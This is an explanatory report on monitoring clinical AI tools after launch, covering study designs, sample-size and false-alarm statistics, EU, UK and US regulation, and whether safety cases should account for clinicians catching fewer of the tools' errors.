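A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing would have changed without the tool. An interrupted time series allows for a trend that was already under way. A standard form of the model is

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*X* + *b*₃(*t* − *t*₀)*X*

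where *Y* is the result in month *t*, *t*₀ is the month of launch, and *X* is 0 before launch and 1 afterwards. The earlier trend is *b*₁, any sudden jump at launch is *b*₂, and any change in the trend is *b*₃.

Suppose the median time to read an X-ray falls by half a second a month for two years, from 60 to 48 seconds, and then the hospital introduces AI. A year later the median is 40 seconds. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole eight-second fall to the tool, but the earlier trend would have produced six seconds of it anyway.

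Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to decide in advance what kind of change they expect, because if they try several, one may fit by chance. Deskilling would probably appear as a gradual change in trend, perhaps after a delay, while a new screen layout might cause an immediate jump. The analysis also needs a long series of measurements. Their example, on Italy's smoking ban and hospital admissions for heart problems, covers 59 months. The Polish colonoscopy study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Medical Brief, so the period before AI was mostly in autumn and the period after it mostly in winter. With so little data, nobody can separate the effect of AI from an earlier trend or a seasonal pattern.

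A long series still can't rule out the effect of another change in the same month, but comparison sites can help. If hospitals introduce the tool at different times, and agreement or reading time changes at each hospital when the tool arrives, the tool is a more likely cause than something that affected all of them at once. Hospitals that volunteer to go first may be better staffed or keener on AI, so it is better to choose the order at random. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis in Environmental Epidemiology* calls this a stepped-wedge design.

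Randomising access can be practical. The Veterans Health Administration could not afford an AI device for colonoscopy at every centre, so it allocated the devices at random. The adenoma detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points, from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent, at the 42 facilities with AI and fell by 0.7 points at those without it. The estimated benefit is therefore 4.9 points before adjustment for other differences. Among endoscopists whose detection rate started below 40 per cent, 55 per cent reached that level at facilities with AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But 20 per cent also did so at facilities without AI, some of them probably because an unusually bad period had ended, so crediting the tool with all of the improvement would have overstated its effect.

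The study could not determine whether AI had caused deskilling. Its data did not show which colonoscopies used AI, so the researchers could not pick out unaided procedures at the facilities that had the devices. The Veterans Health Administration then used the results to justify buying devices for all its facilities, which will remove the comparison group. To study deskilling, a hospital group would have to test unaided performance at sites with and without AI before every site has it.

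Randomising rooms or days is easier than randomising whole hospitals, but it provides a different baseline. In the Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, half of the endoscopy rooms had AI. The other rooms give a good estimate of current unaided practice, but if endoscopists move between rooms, their unaided work may already reflect months of exposure to AI.

Withdrawing a tool gives the most convincing evidence when behaviour reverses quickly. If patients mention alcohol less often after a clinic introduces a scribe, and more often again after the clinic stops using it, the scribe is a plausible cause. A lasting loss of skill would not reverse at once, so the hospital has to compare the last phase with the first, and much else may have changed in between. For example, the share of the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists' patients who came because of symptoms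 rose from 52 per cent in the first phase to 63 per cent in the last. Patients also lose any benefit of the tool while it is withdrawn.

### How many cases does a comparison need?

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the number of cases needed in each period is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

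where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in the two periods. The 7.85 comes from the choice of 80 and 5 per cent. To detect a fall in adenoma detection from 28 to 22 per cent, a hospital needs about 810 colonoscopies in each period. To detect a fall from 28 to 25 per cent, it needs about 3,390. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases.

The Polish study had fewer than 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a three-point fall. An observed fall had to be at least about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true fall was three points, any statistically significant fall would have overstated it by at least about half.

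Comparing a department with a fixed standard requires fewer cases, because the standard does not vary by chance. About 420 colonoscopies would be enough to detect that a department's true rate was 22 per cent when the standard was 28. The Norwegian trial planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase to detect a rise from 30 to 35 per cent, but the formula above gives about 1,370. The researchers may have treated the 30 per cent as fixed, which would require close to 688 per phase. They later increased the planned total from 4,128 to 5,000.

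These calculations treat every case as independent, but cases read by the same clinician tend to resemble each other. When a hospital compares different groups of clinicians, such as those at sites with and without AI, it should multiply the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases per clinician and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike one clinician's cases are. A rough calculation from the Norwegian endoscopists' first-phase results gives a *ρ* of about 0.03, without allowing for differences between their patients. With 100 cases per clinician, the multiplier is about 4, so the 810 colonoscopies become about 3,200 in each group, from 32 clinicians. With 40 cases each, the hospital needs only about 1,760, but from 44 clinicians. Adding clinicians therefore helps more than collecting extra cases from the same few.

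A before-and-after comparison of the same clinicians largely cancels out stable differences between them, if each does a similar share of the work in both periods. But clinicians can change by different amounts, and with only four readers at each site, as in the FAMOS study, one person's change can determine the result.

Individual clinicians are even harder to assess. If an endoscopist with a true rate of 28 per cent does 100 colonoscopies in each period, her observed rate has to fall by about 12 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. A hospital that waits for a significant result may miss a serious decline for years.

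### Why do some charts raise false alarms?

If a hospital charts five measures for each of 20 radiologists and tests all 100 results at the 5 per cent level, it should expect about five false alarms even if nobody has changed. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4 per cent. Repeating the tests every month would produce about 60 false alarms a year.

Widening the limits to three standard deviations would reduce false alarms to roughly three a year, because each result would have about a 0.27 per cent chance of crossing them by accident. But stricter thresholds require more data. If the hospital divided its 5 per cent significance level among the 100 tests, it would need about 1,940 colonoscopies per period, instead of 810, to detect a fall from 28 to 22 per cent.

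The hospital would do better to choose one or two main measures for the whole department and use the individual charts as prompts for a closer look. When a radiologist's chart crosses a limit, the hospital could check a new sample of her cases before drawing any conclusion. It should not reuse the original cases, because bad luck in those cases may have caused the alarm. If her results improve after retraining, the hospital should not assume that the retraining worked, since they would probably have improved anyway.

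*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that monitoring methods for clinical AI should come with explicit guarantees about how often they raise false alarms and miss real changes. Hospitals have little practical guidance on how to do this. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 relevant sources, only nine of which described methods that anyone had tested or used in clinical care. The one guideline among them gave little advice on which measures or statistics to choose.

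### Does a non-significant result mean that nothing changed?

A non-significant result may mean only that the hospital had too few cases. To show that clinicians have not become meaningfully worse, the hospital has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest change it would accept. It can rule out an unacceptable fall only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian endoscopists extended to a fall of about five points, which would rule out a six-point fall but not a three-point one. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on the margin, meaning the largest fall the hospital would accept. The hospital has to set that margin before seeing the data, because otherwise it could pick whichever one gives the answer it wants.

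The margin should depend on how much harm a change could do. A hospital might accept a larger fall in adenoma detection if nearly all the missed adenomas were tiny. For a tool that looks for collapsed lungs, it might accept only a smaller fall in detection, because a miss can harm someone the same day.

Ruling out a fall takes about as many cases as detecting one. If the true detection rate stayed at 28 per cent, a hospital would need about 3,520 colonoscopies in each period for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a fall of three percentage points, before allowing for clustering. Few hospitals could collect that many unaided procedures in a reasonable time. The rest could pool data with others that use the same tool, or report the confidence interval and state how large a fall they have not ruled out.

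## What do regulators and professional bodies ask to be monitored?

Regulators ask manufacturers and hospitals to monitor AI tools, but none of the main rules in the EU, the UK or the US clearly requires anyone to measure whether clinicians still catch a tool's mistakes. The most specific advice comes from two non-binding documents, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) and the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*.

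Designing a tool so that people can oversee it is a different duty from measuring whether they do. The manufacturer of a chest X-ray tool designs for oversight by letting the radiologist reject the tool's marks and telling her which tumours it tends to miss. A hospital measures oversight by finding out how many of the unmarked tumours she reports. The tool could pass every design check even if radiologists gradually stopped looking for tumours it had not marked.

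| Instrument | Who has to act | What it asks about people's behaviour | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Design the tool so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias | For medical devices, from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Give oversight to competent, trained staff; monitor the tool's operation | For medical devices, from 2 August 2028 |
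| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Manufacturer | Collect data on the tool's performance in use | For medical devices, from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Gather users' feedback; look for systematic misuse | Since 26 May 2021 |
| Post-market surveillance regulations, Great Britain | Manufacturer | Gather and analyse users' feedback and incidents | Since 16 June 2025 |
| Royal College of Radiologists guidance | Radiology and oncology departments | Check that staff use the AI as intended; track disagreement with it | No (March 2026) |
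| MHRA workshop report | Nobody | Suggests watching for shorter reviews and less feedback | No (June 2026) |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) request for comment | Nobody | Asks how people's use of a device affects its performance | No (September 2025) |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. A manufacturer could probably meet most of these requirements with a clear display, a warning and some training material. The article does not set a share of the system's errors that users should catch.

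Article 26 applies to organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), they must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The article ties the hospital's monitoring to the manufacturer's instructions. If those instructions included testing radiologists every year on tumours the tool is known to miss, the testing would probably become a legal duty. If they covered only technical failures, a hospital might comply without ever looking at how its radiologists behave.

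Six months is also a short time to keep logs for this purpose, since agreement in the pulmonary embolism study took about two years to settle. The system's automatic logs may not include what the radiologist decided.

Article 72 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. A manufacturer that learned its users had stopped checking the output would therefore have some reason to ask whether people could still oversee the tool effectively. But this is an interpretation, because Article 72 does not explicitly require manufacturers to collect data on reliance.

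The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that lawmakers did not adopt a proposal to take medical devices out of the part of the Act where the high-risk rules apply directly. Manufacturers will therefore have to comply with both the Act and device law.

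Some of the overlap may still disappear. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the Omnibus limits certain requirements of the Act where device law gives equal or better protection, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. If the Commission decided that device law already covered Article 72's monitoring requirements, manufacturers would monitor their tools under rules that do not mention automation bias.

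The Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body must assess it before sale. An X-ray tool that marks suspected tumours would normally need this assessment, but an ambient scribe that is not a medical device would not. Older tools may also be exempt for a while. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the Act's grace period for existing systems. Under the original text, the high-risk rules applied to a system already on the market only if its design later changed significantly, although systems meant for public authorities had a final deadline in 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged X-ray tool for years after August 2028 without the new duties applying.

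### EU device law

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to gather data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as people use it. Manufacturers must use the data to look for ways to improve usability, among other things, and should look for systematic misuse in their clinical follow-up after sale. Incidents under the regulation include errors that users make because of a device's ergonomic features, such as a confusing display.

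These duties cover some human behaviour, but they fit over-reliance poorly. A radiologist might use the X-ray tool as the manufacturer intended but search the rest of the image less carefully than she used to. She has not obviously misused the device, and its display has not confused her. If she then misses a tumour that the tool also missed, the manufacturer may not hear about it, because the tool has performed within its stated accuracy and the hospital may record the miss as her mistake.

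The EU may loosen its monitoring requirements for medical devices. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describes a proposal that the European Commission published in December 2025. After the first year, manufacturers of higher-risk devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of every year. They would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. Some software would move to a lower risk class, and tools that no longer needed an outside assessment as a result would also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal.

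### UK law

New post-market surveillance regulations came into force in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. (The Royal College of Radiologists gives the date as 1 October 2024, but that is when a separate set of radiation regulations came into force.) According to the MHRA's workshop report, the new regulations require manufacturers to plan more formally and report more, and are clearer about what manufacturers should do about risks. This surveillance includes incident reports, performance monitoring, user feedback and clinical follow-up.

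A manufacturer could use all of these to detect over-reliance, but would have to choose to look for it. Feedback is a weak source because users who have stopped checking a tool seldom complain about it. The manufacturer also can't easily see what a radiologist wrote in her final report unless the hospital shares the data.

Hospitals have their own duties under DCB0160, and the radiation regulations of October 2024 also require healthcare providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must include each product's current version and the year it was installed. A hospital would need the exact installation date to check whether an update had changed its agreement rate, so it should record that too.

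### The AI Airlock workshop

AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for testing how regulation works for new AI products. On 11 February 2026 it held a workshop on post-market surveillance and software updates, with participants from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators. The workshop's report says it does not represent MHRA policy, but it discusses behavioural drift more directly than any of the laws.

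One of the products at the workshop, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a language model to summarise patients' records. Clinicians review the summaries and can edit or rate them. Participants questioned whether this review would remain an effective safeguard, because clinicians might become less thorough as they got used to the tool. They attributed this to the software, the setting and work pressure rather than to faults in individual clinicians. They also thought manufacturers were responsible for designing products that help clinicians review output properly.

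Participants suggested two warning signs: clinicians spending less time on review and giving feedback less often. Both are easy to log, but participants warned that other things can affect them. Better summaries, for instance, would shorten reviews and leave less to comment on. Feedback may also be too sparse to show much, as it was at Penda Health.

The workshop also covered predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer states in advance which updates it expects to make and how it will test them, so that each update does not need a full reassessment. UK law does not yet formally provide for these plans, though the MHRA supports them.

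Participants pointed out that small updates could gradually reduce how much clinicians think for themselves. An X-ray tool might first make its marks brighter, then show them as soon as the image opens, and later draft a sentence for the report. Each update might look minor and need not change the tool's accuracy, but together they could leave the radiologist with little reason to form her own view. The report says that regulators could treat a change in the quality of human oversight as one that needs managing. However, the participants did not ask for guidance on how to measure it in any of their eight closing suggestions to the MHRA.

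### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

The college is the UK professional body for radiologists and cancer radiotherapy doctors. It published its guidance in March 2026, after a consultation that drew 129 comments. The guidance recommends what departments should monitor but is not binding. It covers AI imaging devices but not language-model tools such as ambient scribes.

The college says departments should monitor "people", "process" and "product". "People" means whether all users are using the AI as clinically intended. The college's main measure of this is how often people disagree with the AI, along with the clinical impact of those disagreements. "Process" means whether the AI handles all the relevant images promptly, and "product" means whether it finds abnormalities accurately.

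In the college's example, radiologists' disagreement with the tool over collapsed lungs rises from 3 to 8 per cent between two audits, and the department responds by reviewing the cases and monitoring the tool more closely. This is sensible if the software has got worse. But growing over-reliance would usually make disagreement fall, so a department that investigated only rises could miss it.

The guidance also sets out an audit for collapsed lungs. The hospital first runs the AI in shadow mode and counts the cases that the original report missed and the AI flagged. Suppose 100 X-rays show a collapsed lung, radiologists miss 8, and the AI flags 6 of those 8. The "enhanced detection rate" is then 6 per cent, which is the most the AI could have added if radiologists had accepted every correct flag and otherwise read as before. The department repeats the audit after the tool goes live. It also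 checks whether emergency doctors spot collapsed lungs before the radiology report arrives, and whether this changes once they have the AI. This check would give the hospital a baseline for human behaviour.

In the more detailed version of the audit, software searches the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs and compares the results with the AI's findings. An expert then reviews the cases where the two differ. The audit counts a case as a true negative when neither the report nor the AI's findings include a collapsed lung, even if the radiologist and the AI both missed one.

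This can make a decline in human checking look like an improvement in the software. Suppose another 100 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the AI flags 90, and radiologists confirm all 90.

| Of the 10 the AI missed, radiologists find | Collapsed lungs found in total | AI's sensitivity, according to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 90 / (90 + 8) = 91.8% |
| 5 | 95 | 90 / (90 + 5) = 94.7% |

The AI's true sensitivity is 90 per cent in both rows. When radiologists catch fewer of its misses, its measured sensitivity rises and disagreement falls, but three more patients go home with an undetected collapsed lung.

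The college says that pathology results or the patient's final outcome are a better standard than the radiologist's report. It also says that a department looking only for change over time may not need to establish the truth in every case, provided it uses the same method throughout. This advice is risky when monitoring over-reliance, because a consistent method would miss the same errors in every audit. A department could reduce the problem by having someone reread a random sample of the X-rays that the AI and the radiologist both called normal.

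Some of the guidance covers staff who do not read the images. In an invented case, a hospital uses AI to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is not approved for children and does not move up the scan of a child with bleeding in the skull. The radiographer who took the scan notices the abnormality but tells nobody because she assumes the AI will flag it. The report comes several hours late. A log of radiologists' agreement with the AI would not have shown that radiographers had stopped passing on what they saw. The hospital responds by sending every child's head scan to the top of the list, and the college also suggests that radiographers report critical findings directly.

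The college recommends training, away from patients, in which staff practise overriding wrong AI results. With a little more work, a department could score these sessions and use them as a seeded error test. The guidance also lists many questions for suppliers, on accuracy, updates, bias, incidents and training. None covers how often users override the tool or whether they catch its errors, but a hospital could easily add both. Mathias and colleagues' practical guide to human-factors risks, published in *NEJM AI*, is another voluntary source.

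### The United States

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. Several of its questions were about people, including how patterns of use and users' interactions with a device affect its performance over time. The request imposes no requirements, and no binding rule on the subject appears to have followed as of early December 2026.

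The FDA has since published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including possible ways to monitor them after sale. It took comments until 19 October 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. Any rules based on these ideas might not cover every tool that influences clinicians. Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation. Hospitals used it as decision support software that the FDA had not cleared, so only their own governance applied.

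California passed a law in 2026 that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. The law appears to take effect in January 2027. It is unusual because it requires facilities to achieve a result, and a hospital could hardly show that its clinicians' judgement was independent without some evidence of how they behave. But a regulator might equally accept a written policy that clinicians may always override the AI.

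The professional bodies are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a list of questions about AI systems that take on clinical functions, including what oversight is appropriate and who is accountable. The list does not set requirements for doctors or developers. In the same month, a working group of the Federation of State Medical Boards began drafting recommendations for the boards that oversee doctors.

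### How far does practice follow?

Few manufacturers seem to publish plans for studying their tools after sale. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined the approval documents for 692 devices and found that only 9 per cent included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. The true share could be higher, because some manufacturers may have had plans that they left out of the public documents.

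There is also little research on what the devices do for patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Trials matter for monitoring because they measure how well clinicians perform with a tool under good conditions. Without one, a hospital has no outside results to compare with its own.

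Hospitals' own monitoring is patchy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey that found about a quarter of US hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. The data are four years old, and many hospitals have bought AI since.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. This goes further than the finding, because researchers may not have described arrangements that did exist, and doctors may still check every output in a hospital with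 no formal oversight process. Yesil also does not name the review, so readers can't easily see how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as formal.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds repeated calls for local validation, continuing surveillance and attention to human factors, but little mature evidence from systems in routine care. It concludes that governance of AI after launch exists but is incompletely specified and unevenly put into practice.

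*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust built a checklist from problems in its own AI projects, mainly the introduction of a fracture-detection tool. The trust had studied cases where clinicians and the AI disagreed, and it kept finding gaps in safety, staffing, procurement and monitoring. It has since used the checklist on other projects, including one on chest disease, but nobody has validated it independently. Hospitals are meant to use the checklist before a tool goes live, when they can still record how their clinicians work without AI.

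## Do changes in human behaviour belong in the safety case?

Changes in clinicians' behaviour belong in the safety case if the case relies on clinicians to catch the tool's mistakes. If a hospital leaves them out, it is claiming a protection that it has not checked. It is harder to decide whether the case should also cover harms that involve no mistake by the tool, such as a radiologist losing skill or a patient withholding information.

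### When the case relies on a clinician's check

Suppose an X-ray tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and radiologists catch 70 per cent of its errors. If *e* is the tool's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that radiologists catch, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

At launch that is 5% × 30%, or 1.5 per cent.

| | Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Per 10,000 X-rays |
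|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5% | 70% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Radiologists check less well | 5% | 40% | 3% | 300 |
| Software gets worse | 10% | 70% | 3% | 300 |
| Better software, weaker checking | 3% | 40% | 1.8% | 180 |

If radiologists catch 40 per cent of the tool's errors instead of 70, twice as many errors get through, just as if the tool's error rate had doubled. A hospital would surely reopen its safety case if the software started making twice as many mistakes, so it has the same reason to reopen it when radiologists catch fewer of them. If the hazard log rates a risk as low because a radiologist reads every image, the safety case depends on how many errors she catches.

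Many clinical tools depend on a premise like this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) observes that developers who partly automate critical tasks have so far treated human oversight as a central protection. Yet only six of the 140 papers reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* proposed continued monitoring of systems in use.

The catch rate can also fall because the software improves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI rarely makes mistakes, and then miss the few it does make. In the last row of the table, the manufacturer has cut the tool's errors from 5 to 3 per cent, but more errors get past clinicians than at launch.

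People can quickly come to rely on automation. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 49 experienced drivers who were taught the limits of a partly self-driving car and then commuted in it for a week. By the end of the week, most had stopped watching the road and spent about 80 per cent of the time on their phones or reading. Radiologists may change more slowly, since looking at the image is their job.

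A hospital can't work out the catch rate from radiologists' general accuracy. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes care safer only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases. Suppose the tool misses 10 per cent of tumours, and radiologists working alone miss 20 per cent. If the misses were unrelated, 2 per cent of tumours would get past both. But the tool may mostly miss faint tumours that people also find hard to see. If radiologists missed half of the tumours the tool missed, 5 per cent of all tumours would go undetected instead of 2 per cent.

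The check may also conflict with the reason for buying the tool. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) points out that clinicians must either check everything, which repeats much of the work they would do without AI, or trust the tool to some extent. If a hospital budgets for radiologists to read faster, but its safety case relies on them searching every image as thoroughly as before, one of those assumptions is probably wrong.

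### Harms without a wrong output

Some harms would not appear in the error-catching calculation. A radiologist who has lost skill may miss a tumour when the software is down, or after she moves to a hospital without it. A patient may keep quiet about his drinking because a scribe is recording, even if the scribe makes no mistakes.

For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), Sujan, White and colleagues asked 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an imagined infusion pump that would adjust insulin by itself in intensive care. One nurse doubted that it would save her much time, because altering a pump took seconds and she did it while assessing the patient. A self-adjusting pump would therefore remove one of her reasons to visit the bedside. In their 2019 paper, Sujan and colleagues give the example of a needle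 that comes loose, which the patient may notice before the software does but can only report if someone is nearby.

People expected these effects but had not measured them. The effects still show how a pump could work as designed and weaken a safeguard that nobody had thought to put in the hazard log.

A safety case can't cover every such harm, because its claim is limited to a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital can log "software unavailable" as a hazard, since its own radiologists will have to read X-rays without the software on those days, but it can't reasonably argue about what those radiologists will do at another hospital in ten years.

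### What device standards already cover

Manufacturers of medical devices already have to consider human error. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, covers both a device's intended use and misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. IEC 62366-1, a related standard on usability, defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A radiologist who doesn't search the unmarked part of an X-ray, because she expects the tool to have marked any tumour, seems to be making a use error. If so, including her behaviour in the safety case applies an existing principle to a new kind of error.

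This argument works best for errors that a screen design makes likely from the first use. Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer tests the finished interface with users before sale, and a test session can't reveal a habit that takes two years to form. The standard also excludes deliberate departures from normal use that the manufacturer can't reasonably prevent through the interface. If a tired radiologist knowingly reads only part of an image, against the instructions, the manufacturer could argue that the standard doesn't cover her behaviour.

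ISO 14971 gives more support for continued monitoring. It requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective and to review information from the device's use after sale. If one control is a radiologist's reading, evidence that it works has to include evidence about radiologists. The standard also ranks safe design above warnings and training, so a manufacturer shouldn't rely on a warning in the manual if it could redesign the display. But both standards apply only to medical devices, which excludes many ambient scribes.

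### Manufacturers, hospitals and professional regulators

A manufacturer decides what a radiologist sees on the screen and can state what it assumes she will do, even though it can fairly object that it doesn't control how many X-rays she reads in an hour.

| | What it controls | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Display, alerts, instructions, updates | A statement of what users must do for the tool to be safe, with evidence that they can do it |
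| Hospital | Staffing, time, training, local rules | Evidence that its own staff do it |
| Professional regulator | Who may practise | Standards for individual competence |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the work similarly. Developers define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organisations evaluate the tool locally, train staff and monitor it, and clinicians interpret its output for each patient. Habli and colleagues note that in the UK the MHRA oversees devices, while the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, focuses on how hospitals use them.

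Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* complains that many manufacturers leave it unclear whether clinicians should rely on the output or first evaluate the facts independently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example of clearer instructions, for a tool that interprets head CT scans. The description sets out what the overseer has to do, such as identifying misleading or incomplete outputs in individual cases, and lists what could prevent this, including automation bias, time pressure and uncertainty about when to intervene.

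Hospitals also have to send information back to the manufacturer. Participants interviewed by Sujan and colleagues said that developers and users had only sporadic contact, often after something had gone wrong. One developer said that contracts would have to settle who owned the data and who paid for it. Without such an agreement, a manufacturer might never learn that its assumptions about users were no longer true.

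Another objection is that a clinician's competence is a matter for her professional regulator, such as the General Medical Council for UK doctors. The regulator is the right body to deal with a radiologist who can't read X-rays, but it is poorly suited to a department where everyone's detection rate falls after a software update, because no one has fallen below the standard of her colleagues.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene (summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*). A professional regulator can expect a doctor to learn about the tools she uses, but only the hospital can give her more time for each image. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of governance still falls to the individual clinician.

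### The clinician as failsafe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that nobody should rely on clinicians as a failsafe. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the result, the patient may get unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision and may be liable if the AI is right. They say this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

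In a Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call oversight symbolic. They argue that time pressure, automation bias and the way institutions work often make reviews superficial, according to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a post on a health information forum. That may be true in many places, but the error-catching studies found great variation between clinicians and tasks, so a hospital can't know whether its own reviews are symbolic until it tests them.

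Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain why a patient harmed by an AI-assisted decision will usually find it easier to sue over the clinician's negligence than to sue the developer. To win a product claim in England and Wales, the patient has to prove a defect in an opaque system. Software sold without hardware may not count as a product, and courts judge a product as it was when supplied, which leaves out later updates. A negligence claim needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. The clinician therefore absorbs liability for a system she has little control over. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing such claims, describes the same problem in Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*.

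*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) recommends that AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations until the UK reforms its product liability law. This is based partly on simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth, with actors as patients, in which clinicians generally preferred a version of the tool that showed relevant facts, such as risk scores, without suggesting a decision. Medical Protection's foundation funded the research and had an interest in how the law treats doctors, but the preference fits what clinicians said in interviews.

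Designing a tool to give information rather than a treatment decision might ease a doctor's legal position without making her check reliable. Some chest X-ray tools already work this way by marking suspicious areas, and radiologists can still overlook what they leave unmarked.

All this supports testing clinicians' checks, because a test can reveal that a check listed as a control does not work in practice. It also suggests that the hospital should not rely on reminders in its safety case when the result is poor. If radiologists catch only 40 per cent of the tool's errors, reminding them to be careful leaves the risk unchanged and makes it easier to blame them.

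### Tools that act without review

A hospital could avoid relying on clinicians' checks by letting a well-tested tool act alone. Hardian Health, a consultancy that helps manufacturers with regulation, argues that some manufacturers should aim for products that clinicians can rely on without reviewing each output. It cites its client Oxipit, whose software reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' lists, while people audit a sample. Hardian has a commercial interest in this argument, but others make similar ones. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, and wants regulators to eventually evaluate AI as an independent tool.

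The argument has some experimental support. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though these tasks cover only part of clinical work.

Review reduces the number of errors only if clinicians correct more than they introduce. Suppose an X-ray tool is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. If radiologists correct 40 per cent of its errors but also reject 0.5 per cent of its 9,900 correct outputs, they remove 40 errors and add about 50. Patients might be better off without the review, unless the errors it corrects are harmful enough to outweigh the ones it adds.

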